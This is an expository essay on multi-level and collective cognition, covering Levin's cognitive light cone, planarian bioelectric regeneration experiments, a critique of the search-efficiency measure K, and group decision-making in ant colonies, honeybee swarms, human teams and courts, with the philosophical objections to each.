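To compare goals at different levels, Levin uses the *cognitive light cone*, the largest span of space and time over which a system can pursue goals. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything it could affect or be affected by. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin contrast a bacterium, whose goals concern nearby sugar, with a person, who might work to stabilize food prices over the coming century. A single cell's goals span micrometers and minutes, but cells that share information electrically can maintain something much larger, such as the pattern of an axolotl's limb, which regrows after an injury.

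This gives a concrete meaning to the idea that a whole has goals its parts lack. If Levin is right, no cell in the axolotl has a state that stands for "the limb is complete", but the tissue stops growing when the limb is complete. To find a system's cognitive light cone, one would disturb things of different sizes and see which ones the system works to restore.

Pezzulo and Levin treat the cone as having many dimensions, including the variety of means a system can use, so it doesn't rank minds on a single scale. They suggest that a honeybee, for example, may pursue goals over a large area but only a short time. The size of a goal is also separate from the intelligence used to reach it. A thermostat in a cathedral regulates a far larger space than any cell does, but it has only one way of doing so.

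### Worms that regrow with two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a complete body from a fragment. Like the frog's face, they stop changing once they reach their usual form. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) asked whether they could change the form at which regrowth stops without changing any genes.

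Researchers cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone and put the middle pieces in octanol for about three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels that let charged particles pass directly between neighboring cells, so it breaks the tissue's electrical network into smaller regions. They then moved the pieces to plain spring water and examined them 21 days after the cut. Of 593 pieces, 25% had grown a head at each end and 72% looked normal. The remaining 3% or so had no eyes and no clear shape.

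Durant and colleagues cut the 72% again, some of them as long as eight weeks after the first cut, and let them regrow in plain water. Almost a quarter grew two heads, although octanol washes out of the tissue within a day and untreated pieces of this size never grow two heads in water. The drug had therefore probably affected worms that an experimenter would usually assume it had not.

| Worms the team cut | What the pieces regrew in | Number | Result |
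|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol, then water | 593 | 25% had two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% had two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% had two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% had two heads |
| Two-headed | A drug that changes cell voltage | 102 | 34% had one head |

The team found that the normal-looking worms differed from ordinary worms in voltage. Every cell maintains a voltage across its membrane, and in ordinary planarians this voltage is weaker at the head than at the tail. A voltage-sensitive dye showed that the normal-looking worms that later grew two heads had a region of head-like voltage at the tail as well. The team found no hidden head tissue in their tails, and the tail genes and stem cells they checked were normal.

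The last row of the table is the best evidence that the voltage matters. The drug blocks an ion pump and strengthens the voltage across planarian cells. About a third of the two-headed worms that regrew in the drug came back with one head, and they kept regrowing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 two-headed worms in a control solution regrew two heads. The drug also reduced to 1% the share of normal-looking worms that later grew two heads.

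Other treatments also produce two-headed worms, which makes it less likely that the result is a side effect of one drug. Silencing three of the worm's gap-junction genes has the same effect, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that ivermectin, which opens chloride channels, does too when the chloride in the water weakens the voltage. It is less clear where the worms store the change. The dye shows only the outermost layers of cells, and Durant and colleagues expect that other mechanisms, such as lasting changes in how cells use their genes, may also play a part.

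A lasting change is a kind of memory, but it is weak evidence that tissue has a goal, since a light switch also stays where someone leaves it. Ordinary regeneration is stronger evidence, because pieces of many shapes and sizes reach the same final form. The two-headed worms also show that experimenters can change the form the tissue aims at without impairing its ability to build heads. If the drug had only damaged the building process, we would expect deformed worms more often than complete worms with an extra head.

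The experiment also helps identify the level at which the outcome is determined, which seems to be the fragment. Two neighboring pieces from one treated worm can end up differently, one with a single head and the other with two, so the outcome isn't fixed by a property of the whole parent worm. A single cell doesn't determine it either, because thousands of cells have to build the same head.

### Worms that adapt to barium

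In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) kept worms of the same species in barium chloride, which blocks potassium channels. Nerve cells depend on those channels, and the head has many nerve cells. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated barium.

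The worms lost the tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within a day. This suggests that they had changed which genes they used, not the genes themselves. In the tolerant heads, about 2,700 of 138,026 coding sequences were either more or less active than usual. One of the newly active genes makes an ion channel called TRPMα, and drugs that blocked channels of this type removed the tolerance.

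*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* raises the question of how the cells find the right genes to change. Planarians are unlikely to have encountered barium often enough to evolve a response to it, so the cells seem to have found a new solution. But barium's effects may be less new to them, because worms must have faced other disturbances of their salt balance, and a general response to those might happen to work against barium too.

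A later study from Levin's laboratory makes the general response more plausible. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, measured gene activity in individual worms, whereas the 2019 study had pooled them. They compared 12 worms that had regrown heads in barium with six intact worms and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. The barium worms differed from the intact ones in the activity of only 132 of 39,721 genes. Regrowth in plain water changed the activity of 1,853. The earlier study had no control for regrowth, so some of the differences it found may have come from regrowing a head.

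Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two formed a second group, which is too small to establish that there is a second solution. Whether a worm lived alone or with 29 others also made almost no difference. If each worm had searched independently through a huge number of workable solutions, the patterns would probably vary more. The similarity fits a shared, built-in response at least as well as it fits a search, although an effective search would also produce similar patterns if there were only one or two good solutions.

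This method can't show how the worms adapted. Measuring a worm's gene activity destroys the worm, so the researchers can't follow one animal through the process. They also sequenced only worms that had fully regrown, and some worms died during the experiment. Nobody has yet observed cells going through different patterns of gene activity by trial and error.

### Measuring the search

Chis-Ciure and Levin want to replace arguments over the word "cognition" with a measurement. They describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are impossible, a way of scoring states, and how far ahead the system looks. Each move uses resources such as time or energy. They then compare the system with a search that chooses at random among the same moves.

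If τ_blind is the average total cost of reaching the goal by blind search and τ_agent is the average cost for the system, then its *search efficiency* is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent).

A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0. When the advantages from independent parts of a problem multiply, their K scores add, so a tenfold and a hundredfold advantage together give K = 1 + 2 = 3. The authors hope to use this to add up the contributions of different levels. It doesn't apply to stages whose times add. Two equal tasks done in succession, each ten times faster than chance, are still only ten times faster overall.

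Their first model is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, crawling toward the source of a chemical about ten cell lengths away. The distance L is 100 micrometers. An amoeba that wanders at random spreads out at a rate D of 30 to 40 square micrometers a minute. The model takes the time for a blind search to be roughly L²/D:

- With D = 40, it is 10,000/40 = 250 minutes, or 15,000 seconds.
- With D = 30, it is 10,000/30 ≈ 333 minutes, or 20,000 seconds.

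An amoeba that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient as a blind search, which gives K ≈ 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula for the blind time, L²/2D, would halve that time and lower K by 0.3.

The choice of distance matters more. If the source were ten times as far away, the random walk would take 100 times as long, while an amoeba moving steadily toward it would take only ten times as long. K would rise by one point, although the amoeba would be no more intelligent. In this model, then, K doesn't automatically adjust for the difficulty of a task, contrary to what Chis-Ciure and Levin say.

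The second model is the worm in barium. They suppose that tolerance requires one particular combination of changes in ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. A headless fragment has around 100,000 stem cells, and the model lets each one try a new combination every 30 hours, the time it takes to divide. Going through all the combinations would then take 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm needs 37 days, which is 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so

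K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21.

That is roughly a sextillion-fold advantage. The paper calls its assumptions conservative because the real number of possible patterns is much larger than the number of ways to choose ten genes. But the result depends heavily on the number ten, which nobody has shown to be right. K would be about 3 with three genes and about 0.1 with two, which is hardly better than chance. If the relevant pool were the 132 genes in Kapsetaki and colleagues' study, K for ten genes would be about 8, though this comparison is rough because they measured whole worms and not just heads. K would also be 6 lower if a million combinations worked, rather than the single one assumed.

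A deeper problem with the blind search is that it gets no credit for partial success. If each correct gene change helped the cell a little, the cell could keep that change and then try another. Finding all ten would then take at most 10 × 2,700 = 27,000 trials, which is less than one round for 100,000 stem cells sharing the work. A simple rule of keeping whatever helps could therefore produce a very high K. Such a rule may count as minimal cognition, but it needs far less intelligence than the word "sextillion" suggests.

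### A rolling ball and a self-sorting list

A ball rolling downhill can also get a high K. Suppose a groove runs down to a cup and has 200 equal steps marked along it. A random walker that starts at the top, where it can only move down, takes an average of 200² = 40,000 moves to reach the cup. The ball takes 200, so K = log₁₀(40,000/200) ≈ 2.3, as high as the amoeba's score. Marking 2,000 steps on the same groove would raise K to 3.3.

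Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that their definition of intelligence includes reaching the goal despite unforeseen obstacles. A block across the groove stops the ball, as the card stops James's iron filings, but an amoeba can extend its body in a different direction. The amoeba's score doesn't measure this difference because the calculation includes no obstacle. A better test would block the usual path in many ways and compare how often each system still reached the goal.

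Levin might also accept that the ball has a trace of agency. The ball's score would then be less of a problem, but K couldn't be used to persuade anyone who believes in a sharp line between cognition and physics. The paper concedes that K isn't the same thing as cognition in the demanding sense, and it challenges critics to say what K measures if not cognition. One answer is that K measures how strongly something, whether cognition or gravity, directs a process toward an end state.

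Another way to test the argument is to use a system so simple that nothing in it is hidden. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) did this in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, using programs that sort lists of numbers. Normally a single procedure looks over the list and moves the numbers. In their version, each number follows its own rule, such as changing places with its right-hand neighbor if that neighbor is smaller. They also "damaged" some of the numbers, which then no longer followed the rule.

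The self-sorting lists handled damage better than the ordinary programs. Sometimes a list became less orderly for a while before getting around a damaged number. In lists that mixed numbers following two different sorting rules, numbers with the same rule tended to gather together during the sorting, even though neither rule took into account which rule other numbers followed.

The detours are relevant to the second step of Levin's argument because nobody explicitly programmed them and they help the list get sorted despite an obstacle. But each number still follows one fixed rule, so the parts fail the minimal test even if the whole list passes it. The clusters are a weaker sign of cognition. They are a surprising side effect, like the delivery robots' traffic jam. If a number's rule is unrelated to its size, the clusters must break up by the time the list is sorted, and the list does nothing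 to prevent this.

The study also gives a reason not to infer a complicated mind from flexible behavior alone. If a few lines of code can get around a damaged element, a tissue may need nothing more complicated to get around an injury. Levin would welcome this conclusion, since he wants to show that very simple systems can begin to solve problems. A critic would conclude instead that problem-solving has little to do with thinking.

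### Equivocation, ancestry and learning

Fred Adams makes the critic's point more generally by charging equivocation, or shifting between senses of a word. "Memory" in a worm's tissue may mean only that a past event has a lasting effect. A reader who then concludes that the tissue remembers as a person does is using the word in a different sense.

Chis-Ciure and Levin also use the normal-looking worms to answer Adams's demand for representations, since the voltage pattern can correspond to two heads while the body has one. The pattern does resemble a blueprint more than a photograph. But fewer than a quarter of these worms grew two heads. If they all had the pattern, most didn't grow what it supposedly represented. Perhaps only some had it, but the published voltage comparison can't settle this because it covers only the worms that did grow two heads. Even if the pattern always matched the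 number of heads that grew, Adams could still say that it causes two heads without meaning "two heads".

The charge of equivocation doesn't refute the argument for someone who uses the minimal sense throughout, but it does limit what the argument can establish. The fact that tissue pursues an anatomical goal doesn't show whether it has beliefs or can think about absent things.

According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, Carrie Figdor objects on evolutionary grounds to the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions" across unrelated organisms. Biologists identify many traits partly by their history. Bats and flies both use their wings to fly, but the wings evolved separately and from different materials, so findings about one may not hold for the other. Figdor thinks cognitive functions also evolved together with the structures that carry them out. If so, similar behavior in a neuron and a skin cell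 doesn't show that they share a capacity.

Chis-Ciure and Levin again judge a description by whether it leads to new discoveries. They add that their models include organism-specific details, such as how fast an amoeba moves and how often a worm's stem cells divide. This answers the complaint that the descriptions are careless, but it doesn't show that the capacities are the same, since engineers can usefully apply the same equations to a bird and an airplane. Figdor's objection weakens the idea that cognition is a single thing that grew from cells to people more than it weakens the claim that particular tissues solve problems.

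Much of the traditional evidence for minds in animals comes from associative learning, in which an animal learns to connect two things. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned to salivate at a signal after he had repeatedly paired it with food. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary, Loy and colleagues reviewed a century of attempts to find such learning in single-celled organisms, including the bacterium *E. coli*, the swimming cell *Paramecium* and the slime mold *Physarum*. They found clear limits to it, and some of the results didn't replicate.

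Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that these experiments are difficult and say that their field benefits from such corrections. They also mention simulations in which networks of genes, represented by equations, respond to paired signals as Pavlov's dogs did. These simulations show that such networks could learn, but they can't make up for a failed replication in living cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin also argue that no clear boundary separates simple forms of learning from cognition, but this is an argument about definitions and doesn't change the experimental results.

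Minimal cognition doesn't require associative learning, so weak evidence for associative learning in cells doesn't refute Levin's second step. But it matters for multi-level cognition, which requires the parts as well as the whole to pursue goals. The worms and the scrambled tadpoles are evidence about tissues and organs. The evidence for single cells is thinner and comes from cases such as the amoeba, which lives independently for part of its life, and the giant newt cell that bends into a tube.

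### Whether a part of an animal can think

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would reject much of this whatever the data showed. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that words such as "thinks", "believes" and "decides" apply to whole animals and not to their parts. A person's brain makes it possible for her to decide to have lunch, but it makes no more sense to say that her brain decides than that her legs go for a walk by themselves. They call this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, from mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Their objection is mainly to neuroscientists who say that the brain thinks, but it seems to apply even more strongly to similar claims about a kidney cell.

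Bennett and Hacker's claim is about meaning rather than an experimental finding. They say that we learn what "thinking" means from the behavior of people and animals, and that we have no idea what would count as a brain thinking. Further experiments on voltage patterns couldn't refute this claim.

Daniel Dennett replied that scientists often extend ordinary words to new cases and that the extension is legitimate if it explains something. He had long explained minds by dividing them into teams of simpler agents, such as one that recognizes faces and one that recalls names. Each agent is divided in the same way until the tasks are so simple that a machine could do them. The agents become less capable at every step, so the series ends. This addresses critics' worry that a little person inside the head would need another little person inside his. On this view, a part of the brain may have something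 like a simple belief, though it doesn't believe things as a person does.

William Lycan developed a similar view in *Consciousness* (1987). He argued that something can have a function at one level and serve as material at the next, and he rejected a single split between mental function and biological structure. A cell is a piece of structure to someone who studies organs, but a system that performs functions to someone who studies molecules. Similarly, a department is both an organization of people and a component of a firm.

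These replies show that describing parts as agents can be coherent and useful, but not that any particular part is an agent. Dennett's series ends in mechanisms, and whether a skin cell is still an agent or already a mechanism is an empirical question. He was willing to place cells fairly high in the series, and in 2020 he and Levin wrote an essay that used the language of goals for cells.

Planarians are also a problem for Bennett and Hacker's rule. The middle of a worm is part of an animal, so on their view it can't have goals. If someone cuts off the head and tail, the middle starts to regrow them, and three weeks later it is a whole animal. Bennett and Hacker could say that it acquires the relevant capacities somewhere along the way, as a human embryo does. But it starts rebuilding the worm while it still has no head, and a rule based only on whether something is a whole animal doesn't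 settle how to describe what it is doing then.

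## Above the individual: colonies, teams and organizations

If a tissue can pursue a goal because of how its cells work together, a group of animals or people might pursue one for the same reason. Philosophers usually defend this idea with functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job. What matters is what brings the state about and what it leads to, not what it consists of. Applied to groups, the argument is:

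1. Anything with the right functional organization has cognition, whatever its parts are.
2. Some groups have that organization.
3. Some groups therefore have cognition.

### How much organization is enough

Marr's cash register example makes the first premise plausible for arithmetic, since a machine and a child with a pencil can both add. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about pain. An octopus and a person have very different nervous systems, yet most people think both can be in pain, so pain can't be the same thing as one kind of tissue.

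The first premise leaves open how closely a group would have to resemble a familiar thinker. The philosopher Robert Rupert has argued that notebooks and files don't work as human memory does, using details such as people's better memory for words they produced themselves than for words they only read. But requiring every quirk of human memory for cognition would also exclude many animals, while requiring only that a system store information and act on it would include vending machines. The minimal sense of cognition lies between these two standards, and under it the premise, like the first step of Levin's argument about cells, is more or less a definition.

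Organizations also seem to do better than cells on Adams's demanding test. A company's accounts can be wrong, and they can record that Acme owes the company money without recording that the company's largest customer does, even if Acme is that customer. This looks like the water and H₂O example. A critic can reply that the accounts mean something only because people can read them, so the company's representations get their meaning from its staff.

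### Ant colonies and decoys

Some of the best evidence for the second premise comes from giving individuals and groups the same choice. Suppose a shopper is torn between a cheap phone with a poor camera and an expensive one with a good camera. If the shop adds a third phone that costs even more than the expensive one and has a slightly worse camera, the expensive one may start to look like good value. Psychologists call the third phone a decoy. Honeybees and hummingbirds make similar mistakes when choosing nectar.

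According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered 26 ant colonies two artificial nests. Nest A was dark inside, which suggests thick walls, but its wide entrance was harder to defend. Nest B had a narrow entrance but was bright inside. About equal numbers of colonies chose each. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest like B but even brighter. If this decoy had made B more attractive, as a worse alternative can for a shopper, more colonies would have chosen B, but the decoys made no difference.

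In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave isolated ants and whole colonies the same choice of nests. After seeing an unattractive decoy, the isolated ants switched their preference between the two better nests, while the colonies kept theirs. The colonies' consistency therefore can't be explained by single ants ignoring decoys.

The likely reason is that most ants in a colony visit only one nest, so they rarely compare nests. A worse nest nearby can't make B more attractive to an ant that has seen only B. The usual "wisdom of crowds" works differently, by averaging many guesses so that their random errors cancel. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction, as the isolated ants did. The colony avoids this error by dividing the information among its members.

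*Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) found that lone ants did better than colonies when the task was easy. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites earlier findings that a lone ant takes longer to move when two nests are similar, while a colony takes less time. Decentralized systems also don't always make consistent choices. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes ant colonies as immune to irrationality only in some situations, and notes that a slime mold, which has no brain, changes its food preferences when it has more options.

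If colonies and ants make different mistakes at different speeds, the colony probably has a decision process of its own. But simple rules may be enough to produce it. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* describes a model in which an ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it or rejects the nest and keeps searching. If equal numbers of ants inspect a good nest and a mediocre one, and 80% accept the good nest but only 40% accept the mediocre one, recruiters build up twice as fast at the good nest. The gap widens as their recruits start recruiting. In this way the colony compares the nests, although no ant in the model does. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a model of this type reproduces the choices of real colonies.

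*Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* reports that a single worker can make the colony's choice of nest if it sees all the nests in time. Most workers don't, but one that did could hold the goal of reaching the better nest. Whether the colony has a goal that none of its ants holds therefore depends on how information is spread among them.

Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, found that ant colonies leave the nest when the ground gets too warm, and that larger colonies leave at higher temperatures. Their model explains this by a balance between ants exciting their neighbors and inhibition across the whole colony. Two equally sensitive ants could therefore leave at different temperatures if their colonies differ in size.

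### Honeybee swarms and stop signals

Honeybees face a similar choice when a swarm leaves its hive. Several hundred scouts search for a hole where the swarm could live. A scout that finds a good one returns and performs a waggle dance, a repeated run whose direction and length tell other bees where to look. Scouts gather at the sites until one has a quorum. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley et al., 2011) investigates how one site wins.

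Honeybee scouts sometimes butt a dancer with their heads while making a short vibration. A dancer usually ignores one of these stop signals, but several make her more likely to quit. In 109 dances recorded in three swarms, the 525 stop signals came disproportionately near the ends of the dances.

To find out which scouts send stop signals to which dancers, researchers took honeybee swarms to an island with no natural nest holes and offered two of them a choice between two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other color and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the choice, they received 185 from the other color and 210 from their own. By then, stopping all the dances helped to keep the scouts with the swarm for its flight. In two other swarms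 that were offered only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes.

A simple model shows why it matters that scouts target their rivals. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and let *u* be the share committed to neither. Scouts discover each site at a rate γ, recruit others at a rate ρ, lose interest at a rate α and stop dancers for the other site at a rate σ. Then

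da/dt = γu + ρau − αa − σab,

and the equation for *b* is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the terms for discovery and stop signals:

d(a − b)/dt = (ρu − α)(a − b).

A small lead therefore grows only if ρu is greater than α, which requires enough uncommitted scouts. Suppose γ = 0.05, ρ = 1 and α = 0.2. Without stop signals, a tied swarm settles with about 18% of its scouts uncommitted, so ρu is 0.18, any lead shrinks, and the swarm stays deadlocked. With stop signals at σ = 1, about 42% are uncommitted in a tie, so ρu is 0.42, and a tiny lead grows until almost every committed scout favors one site. Stop signals free scouts without directly favoring either side, and the larger side then recruits more of them.

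In Seeley and colleagues' analysis, the deadlock persists if scouts stop every dancer they meet. It breaks only if they target dancers for rival sites and stop them often enough, which they can do without knowing that there is a tie.

In some models of choice in the primate brain, populations of neurons likewise gather evidence and inhibit one another until one population reaches a threshold. This directly supports the second premise, because the swarm and the modeled neurons are organized in the same way but made of different materials. However, it supports the premise for only one kind of choice, and a brain does many other things.

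### The piano-movers puzzle

Ants and people both carry large loads in teams, so Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) could give both species, in groups of different sizes, the same puzzle. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, the groups had to move a T-shaped object through three chambers connected by narrow slits. The object fits through only after an indirect series of turns, so the obvious moves fail.

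According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants, which mistook the object for food, worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, while people worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. Some human groups had to wear masks and sunglasses and avoid speaking or gesturing, so that they could communicate only by pulling, as the ants did.

The blogger Marco Giancotti gives rough success rates in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. Very few single ants solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always solved it if they had enough tries. About 60% of individual people solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with 17% of silent groups and 75% of groups that could talk. People did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human solvers.

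Large ant groups did well because they kept moving in one direction. In the researchers' model, as Giancotti explains it, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds, then tends to pull in whatever direction the load is already moving. A few newcomers can't turn a load that 80 ants are pulling, so it slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. A small group is more likely to wander back into the corner it has just left. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term memory, held in the ants' alignment and not in any single ant.

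Unlike a heavy ball, which also keeps moving in one direction, ants carrying food change how they move when something blocks them. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports that a group that runs into an obstacle starts to swing from side to side along it, which helps the group get around. If every ant pulled toward the nest and the load followed the average pull, the load would just press against the obstacle, as James's iron filings press against the card. The group swings because some ants pull toward the nest while others follow the current motion.

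What individual ants know also matters to the group. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the research group, says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that collective motion gets a load past rocks but would leave it stuck in a dead end, where single ants that know the way free it. Ants also clear small obstacles from the route in advance. In one experiment in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, a load took a median of 182.3 seconds to pass through a corridor full of beads and 12.8 seconds through an empty one. The ants could walk past the beads, so those that removed them were clearing a path for the load. Either they were serving a group goal that they didn't hold themselves, or each of them wanted to get the load home.

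The human results show that capable people don't always make a capable group. The silent groups tended to try the most obvious move, apparently because it was the one move people could agree on without talking. They had the same kind of members as the talking groups, so the difference came from how the members could interact.

### A ship's navigation team

People can also divide a problem so that nobody solves all of it. Edwin Hutchins observed the navigation team of a US Navy ship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks through telescopic sights. Another sailor wrote these bearings down, and another drew them as lines on a chart, which met roughly at the ship's position. A sailor at a telescope could do his job without knowing how to find a position on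 a chart.

During one approach to harbor, the ship's gyrocompass failed. The sailors could now measure directions only relative to the bow, so for every landmark they had to calculate

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation.

Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north. With a relative bearing of 100°, a heading of 30°, a deviation of 2° and a variation of 14°, the true bearing is 146°. Heading, deviation and variation are the same for every landmark at a given moment, so adding them once and reusing the total takes five additions for three landmarks instead of nine.

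The crew had no plan for sharing this work. They tried different sequences, made mistakes, and over a few dozen calculations settled into a stable division of labor. Hutchins argues that nobody designed it, and that each sailor adjusted to what the others were giving him until the team had a workable arrangement, before any of them recognized it.

This is good evidence that a team can solve a problem in a way its members don't plan. It is weaker evidence of a group goal, because at least some of the sailors wanted to know where the ship was. The team may therefore fail the third condition of the working definition of multi-level cognition.

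### Is there a collective intelligence factor?

The psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of two studies, a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Similar analyses of individuals' test scores produce the general intelligence factor, so the team called this one collective intelligence.

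The factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. If these results hold up, a group's ability depends a good deal on how its members interact.

Later studies disagree about whether groups have a general intelligence factor. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalyzed data from several samples and found little support for one. They warned that a general factor could seem to exist because some groups made little effort on any task. In three studies by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), the members' own IQ explained about 80% of the differences in group performance. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined 22 samples, with 5,279 people in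 1,356 groups, and found a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did. But two of the five researchers had also worked on the 2010 paper, so their meta-analysis isn't an independent check.

Even if the factor were undisputed, it wouldn't show that groups think. Relay teams that are fast over one distance are probably fast over others, but the team isn't an extra runner. The factor is relevant to the second premise only if it comes from the group's organization, and Bates and Gupta's results cast doubt on that.

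### The discursive dilemma

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue from logic that a group may have to hold views that its members don't. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain act and he did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
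|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority votes taken together are not. The court would be saying that the contract forbade the act, that the defendant did it, and that he isn't liable, a contradiction known as the *discursive dilemma*. The court can avoid it by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. It then holds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or it can keep the majority's verdict and reject one of the majority's answers to the first two questions.

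List and Pettit reason that an agent has to keep its views consistent, or it can't act on them sensibly. Majority voting on each question can't ensure this. A group that reliably stays consistent must therefore be ready to overrule its majority on some questions because of its views on others. Its view on a question then isn't fixed by what most members think about that question. (How far this extends to other voting rules is a matter for formal theories of aggregation.)

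The problem is more pressing for groups that last. Pettit imagines a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September, a majority also wants to spend more on other programs. If the party has ruled out borrowing, it can't do all three. To honor its earlier decisions, it must reject a proposal that most of its members support. The party's past views limit what its members can do through it, so the group influences its members as well as being influenced by them.

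List and Pettit claim that one can't work out the court's view on liability by asking the judges only about liability. The court's view still depends on its members, because the judges' votes on the first two questions, together with the court's procedure, completely determine the verdict.

The court case also illustrates group beliefs better than group goals. Judge A agrees with the court's verdict, so one member does hold the court's view. An example with three conditions removes this difficulty. Suppose the three trustees of a museum will buy a building only if the museum needs space, can afford the price and likes the site, and each trustee rejects a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the museum decides to buy, although all three trustees oppose the purchase. But someone has to carry out the decision. If an employee looks for another building when the first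 seller withdraws, she holds the goal as part of her job. The museum has a goal that no individual in it holds only if several people share the work so that none of them is aiming at the purchase.

### Rupert's objection

Rupert argues in *Minding One's Cognitive Systems* (2005) and later work that individual minds and their surroundings can explain data like these without any group minds. On the ship, sailors see landmarks, remember procedures and do sums. The chart and the logbook are objects they read and write on. Saying that the team believes the ship is at a certain point seems to add nothing to this description.

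In *Recognizing Group Cognition* (2010), Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone reply that a group can have cognition without anything beyond its members and their interactions. They use a test from William Wimsatt, the philosopher who proposed defining levels by predictability. A property of a whole is a mere sum if it survives rearranging the parts, as the weight of a pile of stones does. By contrast, a swarm could deadlock if scouts aimed their stop signals at random, even though each bee was as capable as before.

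This shows that the swarm's ability to choose depends on its organization. Rupert can accept that, since a bridge also depends on how its parts fit together but doesn't think. To show that the swarm's organization makes it cognitive, Theiner and colleagues need a comparison with individual minds. The bee study provides one for a single kind of decision.

In *Macrocognition* (2014), Bryce Huebner argues that Rupert's standard would also rule out individual minds. Many specialized systems in a person's brain process information and pass on the results. A full account of these systems would, in principle, explain everything the person does, yet we still say that she has beliefs. Huebner doesn't accept every supposed group mind. If a few powerful people set up an organization to carry out their own plans, for example, he sees no reason to credit it with a mind.

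An explanation that mentions only neurons leaves out beliefs and desires, so describing the person's beliefs adds something new. But an explanation of the ship's team already mentions the sailors' beliefs, and the team's supposed belief about the ship's position is much the same as the plotter's. Rupert's objection is therefore strongest when the group's states match its members'. It is less convincing for the museum whose trustees all oppose its decision, or for a colony that compares nests when its individual ants don't.

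Even there, one could describe every vote or every ant. But someone who wants to know whether a decoy will mislead a colony can predict this without following any ants, just as Dennett's observer can predict the effect of a stockbroker's order without tracking his fingers. Whether a useful description is enough to make the group a thinker is what remains in dispute. (Whether the group also causes anything that its members don't is a separate problem.)

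### One agent with a notebook

Rupert first used several of these arguments against the *extended mind*, the idea that a person's mind can include things outside her body. Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced it in *The Extended Mind* (1998) with a story about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art in his notebook and goes there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up.

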